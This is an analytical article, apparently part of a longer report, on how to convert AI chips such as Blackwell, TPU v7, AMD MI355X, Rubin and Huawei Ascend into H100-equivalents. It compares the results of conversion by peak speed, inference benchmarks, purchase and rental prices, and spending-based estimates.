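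The measured effect of the 72-chip group is less consistent. On GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, SemiAnalysis measured 16,193 tokens per second for each GB300 in a rack and 9,932 for each B300 at the same speed per user. The ratio is 1.6, below the index's 1.9. On another model, MiniMax M3, ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more throughput per dollar than the racks. Quilici and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck in the software that assigns requests to chips and to the lack of well-tuned code for spreading the model across a rack.

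AMD's position depends even more on the model and the software. An MI355X is worth 1.12 B200s by peak 8-bit speed. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it roughly matched the B200 on performance per dollar for complete responses until August 21, 2026. Improvements to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, then put the B200 ahead. On Kimi K3, the MI355X beat even GB300 racks over part of the range when it used AMD's serving software and the racks used vLLM.

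### The TPU v7 against Blackwell

SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) gives the first third-party inference results for Google's TPU v7. It reports "up to 50% better performance per dollar" than the B200 and B300. The result applies under specific conditions:

- The model was Qwen3.5 397B, which Google chose as the first one to get working on its new software.
- All the chips ran in FP8, so the Blackwell chips did not use their 4-bit arithmetic.
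- The same chips read the prompts and generated the answers, although large operators often separate the two phases.
- The model predicted one token at a time, without speculative decoding.

These conditions are fair in that they apply equally to both sides, but they exclude several techniques that Nvidia's customers can already use. SemiAnalysis lists speculative decoding, separate phases, moving caches out of the chip's memory and agentic workloads as the next steps for the TPU software. If each chip used its best available setup, the TPU's advantage could shrink or disappear.

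The result may not carry over to models with large caches. Qwen3.5 replaces much of the usual attention mechanism with one whose memory use stays constant as the conversation grows, so it depends less on memory capacity than a similar model with ordinary attention.

The 50% figure also can't be used directly as a conversion ratio because it measures output per dollar, not per chip. With 50% more output per dollar, a TPU v7 would count as 0.75 B200s if it cost half as much per hour as a B200, and as 1.5 if it cost the same. By peak 8-bit speed, it counts as 1.03. SemiAnalysis calculates the cost both for Google and for an outside customer, so performance per dollar also has more than one value.

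SemiAnalysis now lists the TPU v7 among the chips with agentic results. Agentic tests are a better basis for comparison with the index than the September results because they include long histories and reused caches.

### The speed promised to each user

Which of two chips ranks higher can depend on the speed the operator promises. The table shows output per chip at two speeds, using results from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* for DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, as of July 2026.

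| Chip | At 75 tokens per second per user | At 100 tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 255 | 117 |
| B300 | 247 | 193 |
| MI355X | 91 | 57 |

A B300 counts as 0.97 B200s at 75 tokens per second and 1.65 at 100. Between the same two speeds, an MI355X goes from 0.36 to 0.49 of a B200. Each result comes from the best software setup that SemiAnalysis had tested for that chip, so part of the change may reflect which setups engineers had tuned.

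At a high enough speed per user, the slower chip can't run the model that fast, so the ratio is undefined. SemiAnalysis reports 15,727 tokens per second per GB300 on GLM 5.3 at 152 tokens per second per user, but has no H200 measurement at that speed. An analyst who needs a number must either lower the speed promised to users or count the H200's capacity as zero.

MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons introduced in November 2026, tests systems at many levels of load. It sends coding and office tasks to a model through the same kind of interface that customers use and checks that faster serving has not made the answers worse. NVIDIA (2026) compares Rubin with the GB300 on Kimi K3, with each user guaranteed at least 50 tokens per second.

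| System | Chips | Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user | Wait for first token, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 32 | 1,024 | 41,414 | 50.4 | 4.7 seconds |
| GB300 | 48 | 48 | 2,210 | 56.2 | 2.3 seconds |

Each Rubin chip produced 1,294 tokens per second, 28 times the GB300's 46. Per kilowatt, the ratio is 11, which is the basis for Nvidia's advertised advantage of more than tenfold. In the MLPerf training tests of the same month, a Rubin matched at most about two GB300s. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a similar factor, 1.95, from MLCommons' older inference benchmark in September.

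The ratio of 28 is an unreliable basis for a unit. The GB300 system was running only one request per chip and was still 12% above the promised speed, so it could perhaps have served more users before falling below 50. The threshold also doesn't include the wait for the first token, which was twice as long on Rubin as on the GB300. A three-second limit on that wait would have excluded Rubin's result but not the GB300's.

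Rubin's results also vary widely with load. Nexithon Technologies cites one run with five requests, in which each user received 161 tokens per second and the system produced 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, the total rose to 48,929, but each user received only 32 and could wait more than nine seconds for the first token. The type of hardware was the same, so a conversion ratio for inference is incomplete without the speed per user and the wait for the first token.

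### One workload and one year's software

Inference-based units tie a chip's value to one workload and one year's software. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports Nvidia's claim that software alone made its GB300 racks 2.7 times as fast on the model DeepSeek-R1 in six months. If the H100's software had not improved over that time, a GB300 would have counted as nearly three times as many H100s as before, without any change to either chip.

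Software tuning can even reverse the ranking of two chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company's optimization system, Maxwell, retuned a DeepSeek model for B200s. The company says that the B200s then beat every comparable published GB300 setup on AgentX and reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM on the same chips. Because the GB300s had not received the same tuning, the result shows that a measured ratio can depend more on software tuning than on the hardware, not that the B200 is the better chip.

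A chip's output also depends on equipment outside it, which a list of chips does not show. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which eight B300s served 512 coding sessions. Adding shared flash storage for caches raised output per GPU-hour to 3.7 times the level reached with the chips' own memory alone. Without the added storage, 60% of the work of reading prompts repeated earlier work.

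Defenders of these units can reply that peak speed also assumes a workload, though less visibly than an inference index does. A peak-based ratio is exactly right for dense 8-bit matrix multiplication in which the data is always available and the chips never communicate, but no language model runs that way. The ratio was still nearly correct for the June 2025 training results. For agents on large models, the index and the benchmarks suggest that it is wrong by a factor of five to ten.

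The reply is convincing about accuracy but doesn't address the complaint about stability. Two analysts who measure inference will get the same ratio only if they use the same model, prompts, speed target and software. A modeled index such as Li's falls between measured and peak-based ratios. Unlike a measured ratio, it doesn't change every time a programmer improves the server software, but someone still has to choose the workloads and decide how efficiently each chip runs them.

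Comparing chips on a fixed workload can also undervalue old ones, because their owners can choose what to run on them. Counting an H100 as 0.04 of a GB300 makes sense if both must serve long agent sessions on a very large model. A company with both would more likely give the H100s smaller models or shorter requests, which are less constrained by memory. Quilici and colleagues found that even on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 could compete with the B200 on performance per dollar when few users were active. A mixed fleet can therefore do more useful work than its total in GB300-equivalents implies.

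## Converting by price

A price-based ratio counts a chip as two H100s if it costs twice as much as an H100. If everyone can buy any chip in one open market, nobody will pay the price of two H100s for a chip worth less than that, and competing buyers will push up the price of a chip worth more. Relative prices should then reflect everything buyers value, including memory, software and links between chips, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how much each one matters.

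The H200 shows the appeal of converting by price. It counts as exactly one H100 by peak speed, but it rents for more. In an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey cited by Epoch AI, an H200 rented for $1.60 an hour and an H100 for $1.30, so an H200 counts as 1.23 H100e by rent.

Analysts can compare chips' purchase prices, compare their rental prices, or divide a company's spending on compute by the price of an H100-hour. The first two methods rate chips by price instead of peak speed. The third usually still defines H100e by peak speed and uses price only to estimate how much compute a company has.

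### Purchase prices

The table uses Epoch AI's price estimates, mostly for 2025. Where Epoch AI gives only a range, the table uses the geometric mean of the two ends. The H100 price is an average that includes some H200s.

| Chip | Estimated price | Ratio by price (H100e) | Ratio by peak 8-bit speed (H100e) | 8-bit speed per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
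| GB200 | $37,200 | 1.45 | 2.53 | 1.7 |
| GB300 | $43,200 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 1.5 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,200 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 2.8 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,400 | 1.07 | 2.54 | 2.4 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 5.8 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 0.47 | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 4.2 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | $11,400 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | $8,500 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.8 |

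The invented fleet of 20,000 H100s, 10,000 TPU v7s and 30,000 Trainium2s comes to 62,800 H100e by peak speed but 29,400 by purchase price. The total by price is the cost of the fleet divided by the price of an H100, so a company that negotiates a discount appears to own less compute than one that pays more for the same chips.

Google's and Amazon's chips have low ratios mainly because the companies don't buy them in the market where Nvidia sells. Google designs the TPU with Broadcom, which arranges the manufacturing and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Broadcom's profit is about 60% of the sale price, which implies a price of about $12,000. Amazon owns the company that designs Trainium and pays its outside design partners relatively little.

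Nvidia's margin is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Jensen Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A TPU v7 therefore counts as about 0.8 B200s by manufacturing cost but 0.3 to 0.4 by price. By peak speed it counts as 1.03. The sellers' margins account for most of the gap between the price and peak-speed ratios.

Nvidia's margin partly reflects usefulness, because customers pay it in part for software that works and systems they already know. But the price Google pays for a TPU is a poor measure of how useful the chip is to Google, which would presumably pay far more than $12,000 if Nvidia were its only alternative. Prices paid by outside customers would be more informative. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to such customers, but Epoch AI's price data does not yet include those sales.

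AMD provides a fairer test because it competes with Nvidia for the same customers. By price, an MI300X counts as 0.48 H100e, about half its measured ratio of 0.97 in the LoRA training test. Epoch AI cites a report that Microsoft pays about $10,000 for each chip. The discount could mean that buyers expect more trouble with AMD's software than a tuned benchmark shows, or it could reflect the bargaining power of a few very large customers.

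In China, export controls distort the comparison in the other direction. The H20 has 15% of the H100's peak speed but sold for 45% of its price. Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100, so they compared the H20 with other chips available in China. The price also reflects the H20's memory bandwidth, which is slightly higher than the H100's and makes the H20 much better at generating text than its arithmetic speed suggests.

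The average price of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 rose from about $6,400 in 2024 to $8,500 in 2025, although its specifications didn't change. Epoch AI calculates these averages by dividing the company's revenue by the number of chips sold. The H100 became cheaper over the same period, so the Siyuan 590's price-based value rose from 0.23 to 0.33 H100e. To explain the price increase, Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance, which probably bought about 80% of the 2024 supply, may have received a steep discount, and that the US ban on H20 exports in 2025 removed a competitor.

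The price estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's ranges are $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 in 2025 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9. Analysts also need prices that cover comparable equipment. SemiAnalysis puts the cheapest GB200 racks at $3.2 million, or about $44,000 per GPU, and an eight-chip H100 server for the largest cloud companies at $190,000, or about $24,000 per GPU. At those prices a GB200 counts as 1.9 H100e instead of 1.45, but the rack price includes more network equipment.

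### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI also publishes a series on chip performance per dollar. It divides the total performance of all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The table gives Epoch AI's results for the last quarter of 2025, next to a recalculation using only 8-bit speed.

| Chip | Spending (billions) | Performance per dollar, Epoch AI (H100 = 1) | 8-bit speed per dollar (H100 = 1) |
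|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | $15.5 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | $32.0 | 2.33 | 1.55 |
| Trainium2 | $1.3 | 4.38 | 4.3 |
| TPU v6e | $1.6 | 5.88 | 5.88 |

The GB300's score is higher than its 8-bit speed can explain because the series measures performance by TPP, which counts the chip's 4-bit speed. The GB300 ranks above the GB200 by this measure, but a buyer who uses only 8-bit arithmetic gets less speed per dollar from the GB300.

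How chips are counted also affects the overall trend in performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that it grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. GB300s made up more than half of spending by the end of 2025. Counting them by 8-bit speed would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 by 18%, and growth since the start of 2023 would be about 2.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

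*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the cost of a given amount of 16-bit arithmetic on data-center GPUs has fallen by 30% a year. Epoch AI's estimate is close, since its 49% annual growth in performance per dollar is equivalent to a 33% annual fall in cost. The two estimates measure slightly different things because Epoch AI gives more weight to the best-selling chips.

The series uses one typical price per chip, except for the H100. TPUs and Trainium2s look especially cost-effective because their purchase prices are low, but Epoch AI warns that an outside customer would probably pay more. The v6e's 5.88 is therefore based on a low price available to Google.

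### Rental prices

Renting brings more chips into one market, because customers can choose between clouds every time a contract ends. Rent also reflects what a chip can do now, while a purchase price depends on how many years of work the buyer expects from it. The table compares rents for three-year contracts, from the SemiAnalysis survey of August 2025, with hourly rents for September 7, 2026, from Ornn, a trading platform for AI compute. 정 (2026) reports the Ornn rents in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

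| Chip | Peak 8-bit ratio (H100e) | Rental ratio, August 2025 (H100e) | Rental ratio, September 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| B200 | 2.27 | – | 2.06 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2.54 | – |
| GB300 | 2.53 | 3.05 | – |

In 2025 the GB200's rental price was almost exactly proportional to its peak speed, and the H200 and GB300 rented at premiums of roughly 20% for features not reflected in their 8-bit speed. Rental prices give much more plausible ratios than purchase prices, which put the GB200 at only 1.45 H100e.

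The difference between the two GB200 ratios suggests that the H100's purchase price was out of date. At the August 2025 rents, rental income would cover the price of an H100 in 2.2 years and that of a GB200 in 1.3 years, before electricity and other costs. Few buyers still chose the H100. Spending on new H100s and H200s fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

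On the inference index discussed earlier, a GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for agentic work, but customers in 2025 paid only three times as much to rent one. If customers had used these chips only for long agent sessions, almost nobody would have rented an H100 at a third of the GB300's price. H100s kept their value because they were also useful for other work. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) notes that H100s were still the best value for some training jobs.

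No comparable market price exists for many custom chips. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* lists the company's rental indices, which cover five Nvidia chips and AMD's MI300X but no TPU or Trainium chip. SemiAnalysis tracks more chip models, all from Nvidia and AMD. Google and Amazon rent out their own chips, but each is the main seller and sets the price.

### What the rental indices measure

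Published rents for the same chip can differ widely because they refer to different kinds of deals.

| Date | Kind of price | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Three-year contract, SemiAnalysis | $1.30 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | $2.35 |
| August 2026 | Hourly cloud rent, Ornn | $2.69 |
| September 7, 2026 | Hourly cloud rent, Ornn | $3.28 |
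| October 16, 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 |
| October 12–18, 2026 | Median advertised rate | $3.53 |

The October 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised rate is a provisional median of 36 listings and is 29% higher than the index of completed rentals at specialized GPU clouds. Using the advertised rate for one chip and the completed-rental index for another would introduce that difference into the ratio.

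SemiAnalysis argues that advertised prices are a poor guide because most customers rent under private contracts of at least six months. Clouds also tend to leave advertised rates unchanged for long periods, so when demand surges, chips become scarce before those rates rise. For its one-year index, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies each month and checks their answers against actual deals. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a newer index that combines prices collected from the market with survey data, but it has survey data only for the H100.

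### How a shortage changes the ratio

The one-year rental price of an H100 rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand from coding agents and image and video generation, and to a jump in memory prices that led some cloud companies to delay new servers. By March, it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time.

Rents for different chips rise by different percentages, which changes the ratios between them. The investor Tunguz, also citing Ornn, reports that the B200's rent rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in the six weeks after early March 2026, and that its premium over the previous generation, the H200, grew from $0.28 to $1.80. A B200 was therefore worth 1.14 H200s at the start and 1.57 at the end. A fleet of 10,000 B200s would have gained 4,300 H200-equivalents in those six weeks, even though the chips stayed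 the same.

Tunguz links the jumps to new AI models that need Blackwell's larger memory. If that is the cause, part of the change reflects a real gain in the B200's usefulness. A shortage can also have the opposite effect. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to H100s, whose rent rose by 22% in a month. Because the H100 is the reference chip, an increase in its rent lowers the ratio of every chip whose rent rises more slowly.

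Rents can also fall quickly. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents had risen over the year while the prices customers pay for tokens plunged. A higher rent is therefore weak evidence that a chip's output has become more valuable.

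### From spending to H100e

AI developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI (2026) often infers their compute from electrical power or spending. The spending method uses the formula

H100e = annual spending on compute ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. In its data on AI chip users, Epoch AI relies mainly on this method only for Anthropic at the end of 2024:

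1. News reports put Anthropic's spending on cloud compute at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025.
2. Spending was growing fast, so the rate at the end of 2024 was well above that year's average. Steady growth would imply about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that more of the growth came later in 2025, which gives $3.58 billion.
3. It assumes a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, with a 90% range of about $1.50 to $2.50. One-year H100 rents were slightly above $2 in 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it had longer contracts and used cheaper TPUs and Trainium chips.
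4. Dividing $3.58 billion by $1.95 × 8,760 gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

Epoch AI also uses this method to estimate how much compute Meta's AI lab rents from other companies, which was about 91,000 of the lab's 996,000 H100e at the end of 2025. For OpenAI, Epoch AI uses spending only to check an estimate based on power. The two estimates are close for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100e from spending and 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is 506,000 H100e, about a third higher than the power estimate of 384,000.

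The method is less reliable for comparing companies that use different chips. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but by Epoch AI's power-based estimates it had 68% as many H100e at year-end. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including faster growth late in the year and the lower cost of the custom chips Anthropic uses. Google DeepMind's costs are probably lower still. Epoch AI reasons that TPUs cost DeepMind less than $1 per H100e-hour, since Google owns them and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin.

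The right price also depends on when the developer signed its contract and for how long. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that data-center contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt of power, while those of five years or more bring in a quarter to just under half as much.

The resulting error can be large. In a recent deal, SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, presumably Blackwells, for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch AI counts them as about 280,000 H100e, so the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. An analyst who knew only the payment and converted it at the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI used for Meta's 2025 contracts would get 940,000 H100e, more than three times Epoch AI's count.

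Higher rents also complicate forecasts. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. If OpenAI's average price per H100e-hour instead rose by 38%, as the one-year H100 rent did, its compute would grow only 2.2-fold. The actual effect should be smaller, since OpenAI mostly rents under long contracts and pays older prices for much of its fleet.

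### Pricing each feature separately

Hedonic pricing is a statistical method for estimating how much each feature of a product adds to its price. For AI chips, an analyst could collect the prices and specifications of many models and fit an equation such as

ln(price) = a + b₁ ln(arithmetic speed) + b₂ ln(memory capacity) + b₃ ln(memory bandwidth) + b₄ ln(link speed) + error

If b₁ were 0.5, doubling a chip's arithmetic speed would raise its price by about 41% if nothing else changed. Adding a term for each month or quarter would separate the effect of a general shortage on prices from the value of the features. The analyst could then calculate any chip's price in the same market and period and divide it by the H100's calculated price.

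This could correct the low ratios of Google's and Amazon's chips. A TPU v7 has 92% of a GB200's 8-bit speed and 92% of its memory bandwidth. Under an equation fitted to Nvidia's prices, it would probably be worth slightly less than a GB200, or around 1.3 H100e, compared with 0.47 from the price Google pays. The 1.3 figure would depend on TPU software being as valuable to buyers as Nvidia's.

Economists have long used the method for computers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Byrne and colleagues, who found that the prices of Intel's processors fell by 42% a year on a hedonic index, which tracks the price of a given level of performance.

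Research on AI chips has tended to use simpler ratios. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) divides individual features by price. Among 68 GPUs with known release prices, memory bandwidth per dollar varied by a factor of 12. These ratios don't show how much of a chip's price buyers pay for bandwidth and how much for arithmetic. Epoch AI's H100e, the export-control measure and the Institute for Progress's unit don't use hedonic prices either.

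One obstacle is that the features tend to improve together. The H200 and H100 are about as close to a controlled comparison as the market offers, because they have the same arithmetic speed. The H200 rented for 23% more than the H100 in August 2025 and 39% more in September 2026, and this premium must come mostly from memory. But the H200's memory is both larger and faster, so we can't tell from the premium which improvement customers were paying for. The GB300 rented for 20% more than the GB200 in 2025, which could reflect its larger memory, its faster 4-bit arithmetic or both.

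There are also few chips to compare. Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar series covers 24. Some are TPUs and Trainium2s, whose prices are close to supplier cost, and others are Chinese chips sold in a restricted market. Removing those leaves mostly Nvidia and AMD chips. An equation could include a separate term for each brand, but Nvidia's term would combine the value of its software with its power to charge more. Only the value of the software belongs in a measure of computing capacity.

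## Chinese chips with uncertain specifications

Chinese chips are the hardest to convert to H100-equivalents because analysts often have no reliable speed for them. Makers publish few specifications and sell different variants under nearly the same name. Independent benchmarks are rare, and the chips are missing from most of the recent rounds of MLPerf Training.

Developers also disclose little about the chips they use. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose documentation mentioned training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

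### Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and its successor, the 910C, which joins two dies in one package. Sources most often put the 910B's 16-bit speed at 320 trillion operations per second, but figures for its subvariants range from 280 to 400 trillion. The usual figure for the 910C is 800 trillion, though SemiAnalysis gives 780 trillion. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei's own engineers, gives a lower figure of 752 trillion, or 376 trillion per die.

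The table doubles each 16-bit speed to get an 8-bit speed and divides by the H100's 1,979 trillion.

| Chip and source of speed | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Conversion ratio (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, lowest | 280 | 560 | 0.28 |
| 910B, most common | 320 | 640 | 0.32 |
| 910B, highest | 400 | 800 | 0.40 |
| 910C, Huawei's engineers | 752 | 1,504 | 0.76 |
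| 910C, SemiAnalysis | 780 | 1,560 | 0.79 |
| 910C, most common | 800 | 1,600 | 0.81 |

The 910B's published INT8 speeds are twice its 16-bit speeds. Epoch AI found no published INT8 speed for the 910C and assumed the same doubling. Huawei's paper indirectly supports that assumption. Zuo and colleagues report that each chip processed prompts at 6,688 tokens per second, or 4.45 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second of peak speed. Dividing these figures gives a peak speed of 1,503 trillion operations per second, almost exactly twice the 910C's 16-bit speed of 752 trillion.

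Epoch AI estimated Huawei's total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from each uncertain range. With about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs sold in 2025, the result was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The 910C accounted for 460,000 of the 530,000.

Uncertainty about the specifications accounts for only part of the interval. With the number of chips fixed, the lowest speeds in the table give 513,000 H100e and the highest give 566,000. Analysts disagree more about how many chips Huawei sold. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs for 2025, which would be about 545,000 H100e at ratios of 0.32 and 0.76. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, or about 378,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval. Specifications mattered more in 2024, when most of Huawei's chips were 910Bs. The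 400,000 sold that year could equal from 113,000 to 162,000 H100e.

The error can be larger when a company doesn't say which chip it has, since a 910C counts as more than two 910Bs. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators but didn't name them. Fifty thousand 910Bs would be about 16,000 H100e, and the same number of 910Cs about 38,000. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) narrows down the possibilities using Meituan's statement that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. That rules out the 910C, which has 128 GB, and points to the 64 GB 910B or a similar chip from another maker.

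### Cambricon's Siyuan 590

Epoch AI collected four public figures for the Siyuan 590, and each gives a different ratio.

| Public figure | Calculation | Conversion ratio (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| "80% of A100" | 0.80 × 0.315 | 0.25 |
| 512 trillion INT8 operations per second | 512 ÷ 1,979 | 0.26 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 4,493 ÷ 15,832 | 0.28 |
| 345 trillion FP16 operations per second | 345 ÷ 990 | 0.35 |

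These figures can't all be right for the same chip. A 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations per second would give a TPP, the export-control score, of at least 5,520, well above Bernstein's 4,493. A TPP of 4,493 would imply 281 trillion at 16 bits or 562 trillion at 8 bits, and neither matches the other published speeds. The sources may describe different variants, or some may be wrong.

Epoch AI uses the INT8 figure, which fits its 8-bit rule and agrees with the comparison to the A100. The 16-bit figure has somewhat better evidence, a slide reportedly from a keynote by Cambricon's co-founder. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025, for which the four ratios give totals from 28,000 to 38,000 H100e. The difference is small next to Huawei's 530,000. It is also similar to the disagreement over sales, since Cunningham cites an estimate of 142,000 Cambricon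 accelerators for the same year.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China by cutting the H100's arithmetic speed and keeping fast memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold for the lighter tier of export controls. The H20's specifications are clear, but its value in H100-equivalents depends more on the conversion method than that of any other chip sold in China in large numbers.

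| Chip | TPP | Ratio by TPP (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ratio by bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| Ascend 910B | 5,120 | 0.32 | about 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The 910B's TPP is Bernstein's figure. Its bandwidth figure is based on the assumption that it uses the same memory as one die of the 910C, which also has 64 GB. With these figures, a 910B is worth 2.2 H20s by TPP but only 0.4 by bandwidth.

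The choice between TPP and bandwidth changes estimates of China's total chip supply. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. By TPP, these equal 150,000 H100s, slightly more than the 129,000 for Huawei's 400,000 910Bs. By bandwidth, they equal 1.19 million H100s, about six times the 910Bs' total.

Real workloads need both arithmetic and bandwidth. Suppose arithmetic limits an H100 for a share f of its time and memory bandwidth limits it for the rest. If a chip does the two kinds of work one after the other, its ratio is

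1 / (f ÷ arithmetic ratio + (1 − f) ÷ bandwidth ratio)

When f is 0.5, the H20 is worth 0.27 H100s and the 910B is worth 0.39. The two chips are equal when f is about 0.26, and below that the H20 is worth more. If software ran equally well on both, a company that mostly generates text from stored caches could therefore get more from an H20, while one that trains models or reads long new prompts would do better with a 910B.

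### CloudMatrix and measured inference

Huawei makes up for slower chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs directly to one another, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 rack. At 0.76 H100e per 910C, a CloudMatrix comes to 292 H100e, compared with 182 for the GB200 rack. According to SemiAnalysis, the CloudMatrix has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's system. It also fills 16 racks, while Nvidia's system fills one.

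Zuo and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, and compared the results with published H100 figures for SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

| Phase | 910C (tokens per second per chip) | H100 (tokens per second per chip) | Measured ratio (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 5,655 | 6,288 | 0.90 |
| Generating answers | 1,943 | 2,172 | 0.89 |

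Both ratios are higher than the 0.76 calculated from the specifications. The 910C's ratio was about 0.85 against DeepSeek's own measurements on the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The 910C also generated tokens slightly faster for each user, at 49 milliseconds per token compared with about 56 on the H100.

The links between chips explain part of this result. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token to a few of its specialized parts, which sit on different chips, and then combines their outputs. With 256 dies or GPUs, the combining step took 149 microseconds on the CloudMatrix and 360 on H800s connected by an ordinary network.

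The test is also relevant to Epoch AI's decision to count INT8 speed. The 910C has no FP8 arithmetic, so Huawei converted DeepSeek-R1 to INT8. The converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, for example, it scored 90.8 and the official service scored 91.1. Developers can therefore use the 910C's full 8-bit speed to run a large model without much loss of quality.

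The main weakness of the evidence is that Huawei tuned only one side of the comparison. Zuo and colleagues built their software for this machine with the company SiliconFlow, but took the H100 results from other people's reports instead of running the same test on both. The generation results for both chips are also based on an assumed 70% acceptance rate for speculative tokens. An H100 can probably do better than SGLang's results from early 2025, so 0.9 is probably too high for two equally tuned systems.

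### Training on Ascend

The 910C compares less well with the H100 in training, mainly because of its number formats. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, which an H100 can run at 1,979 trillion operations per second. A 910C that has to train in 16 bits performs at most 752 trillion, so it counts as 0.38 H100e instead of 0.76.

Utilization could lower the ratio further. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. If that is right, specifications overstate what these chips can do, because peak speed doesn't reflect the engineering and computing time lost to software problems.

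The opposing argument is that a large, well-organized team can recover much of the loss. Individual operations already run almost as efficiently on Ascend as on Nvidia's hardware. Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's attention calculation reached 65.4% of peak arithmetic speed on an Ascend die and 66.7% on an H800, and that INT8 matrix multiplication reached 77% to 83% on Ascend. Utilization is lower in full training runs because chips must also exchange data and wait for one another.

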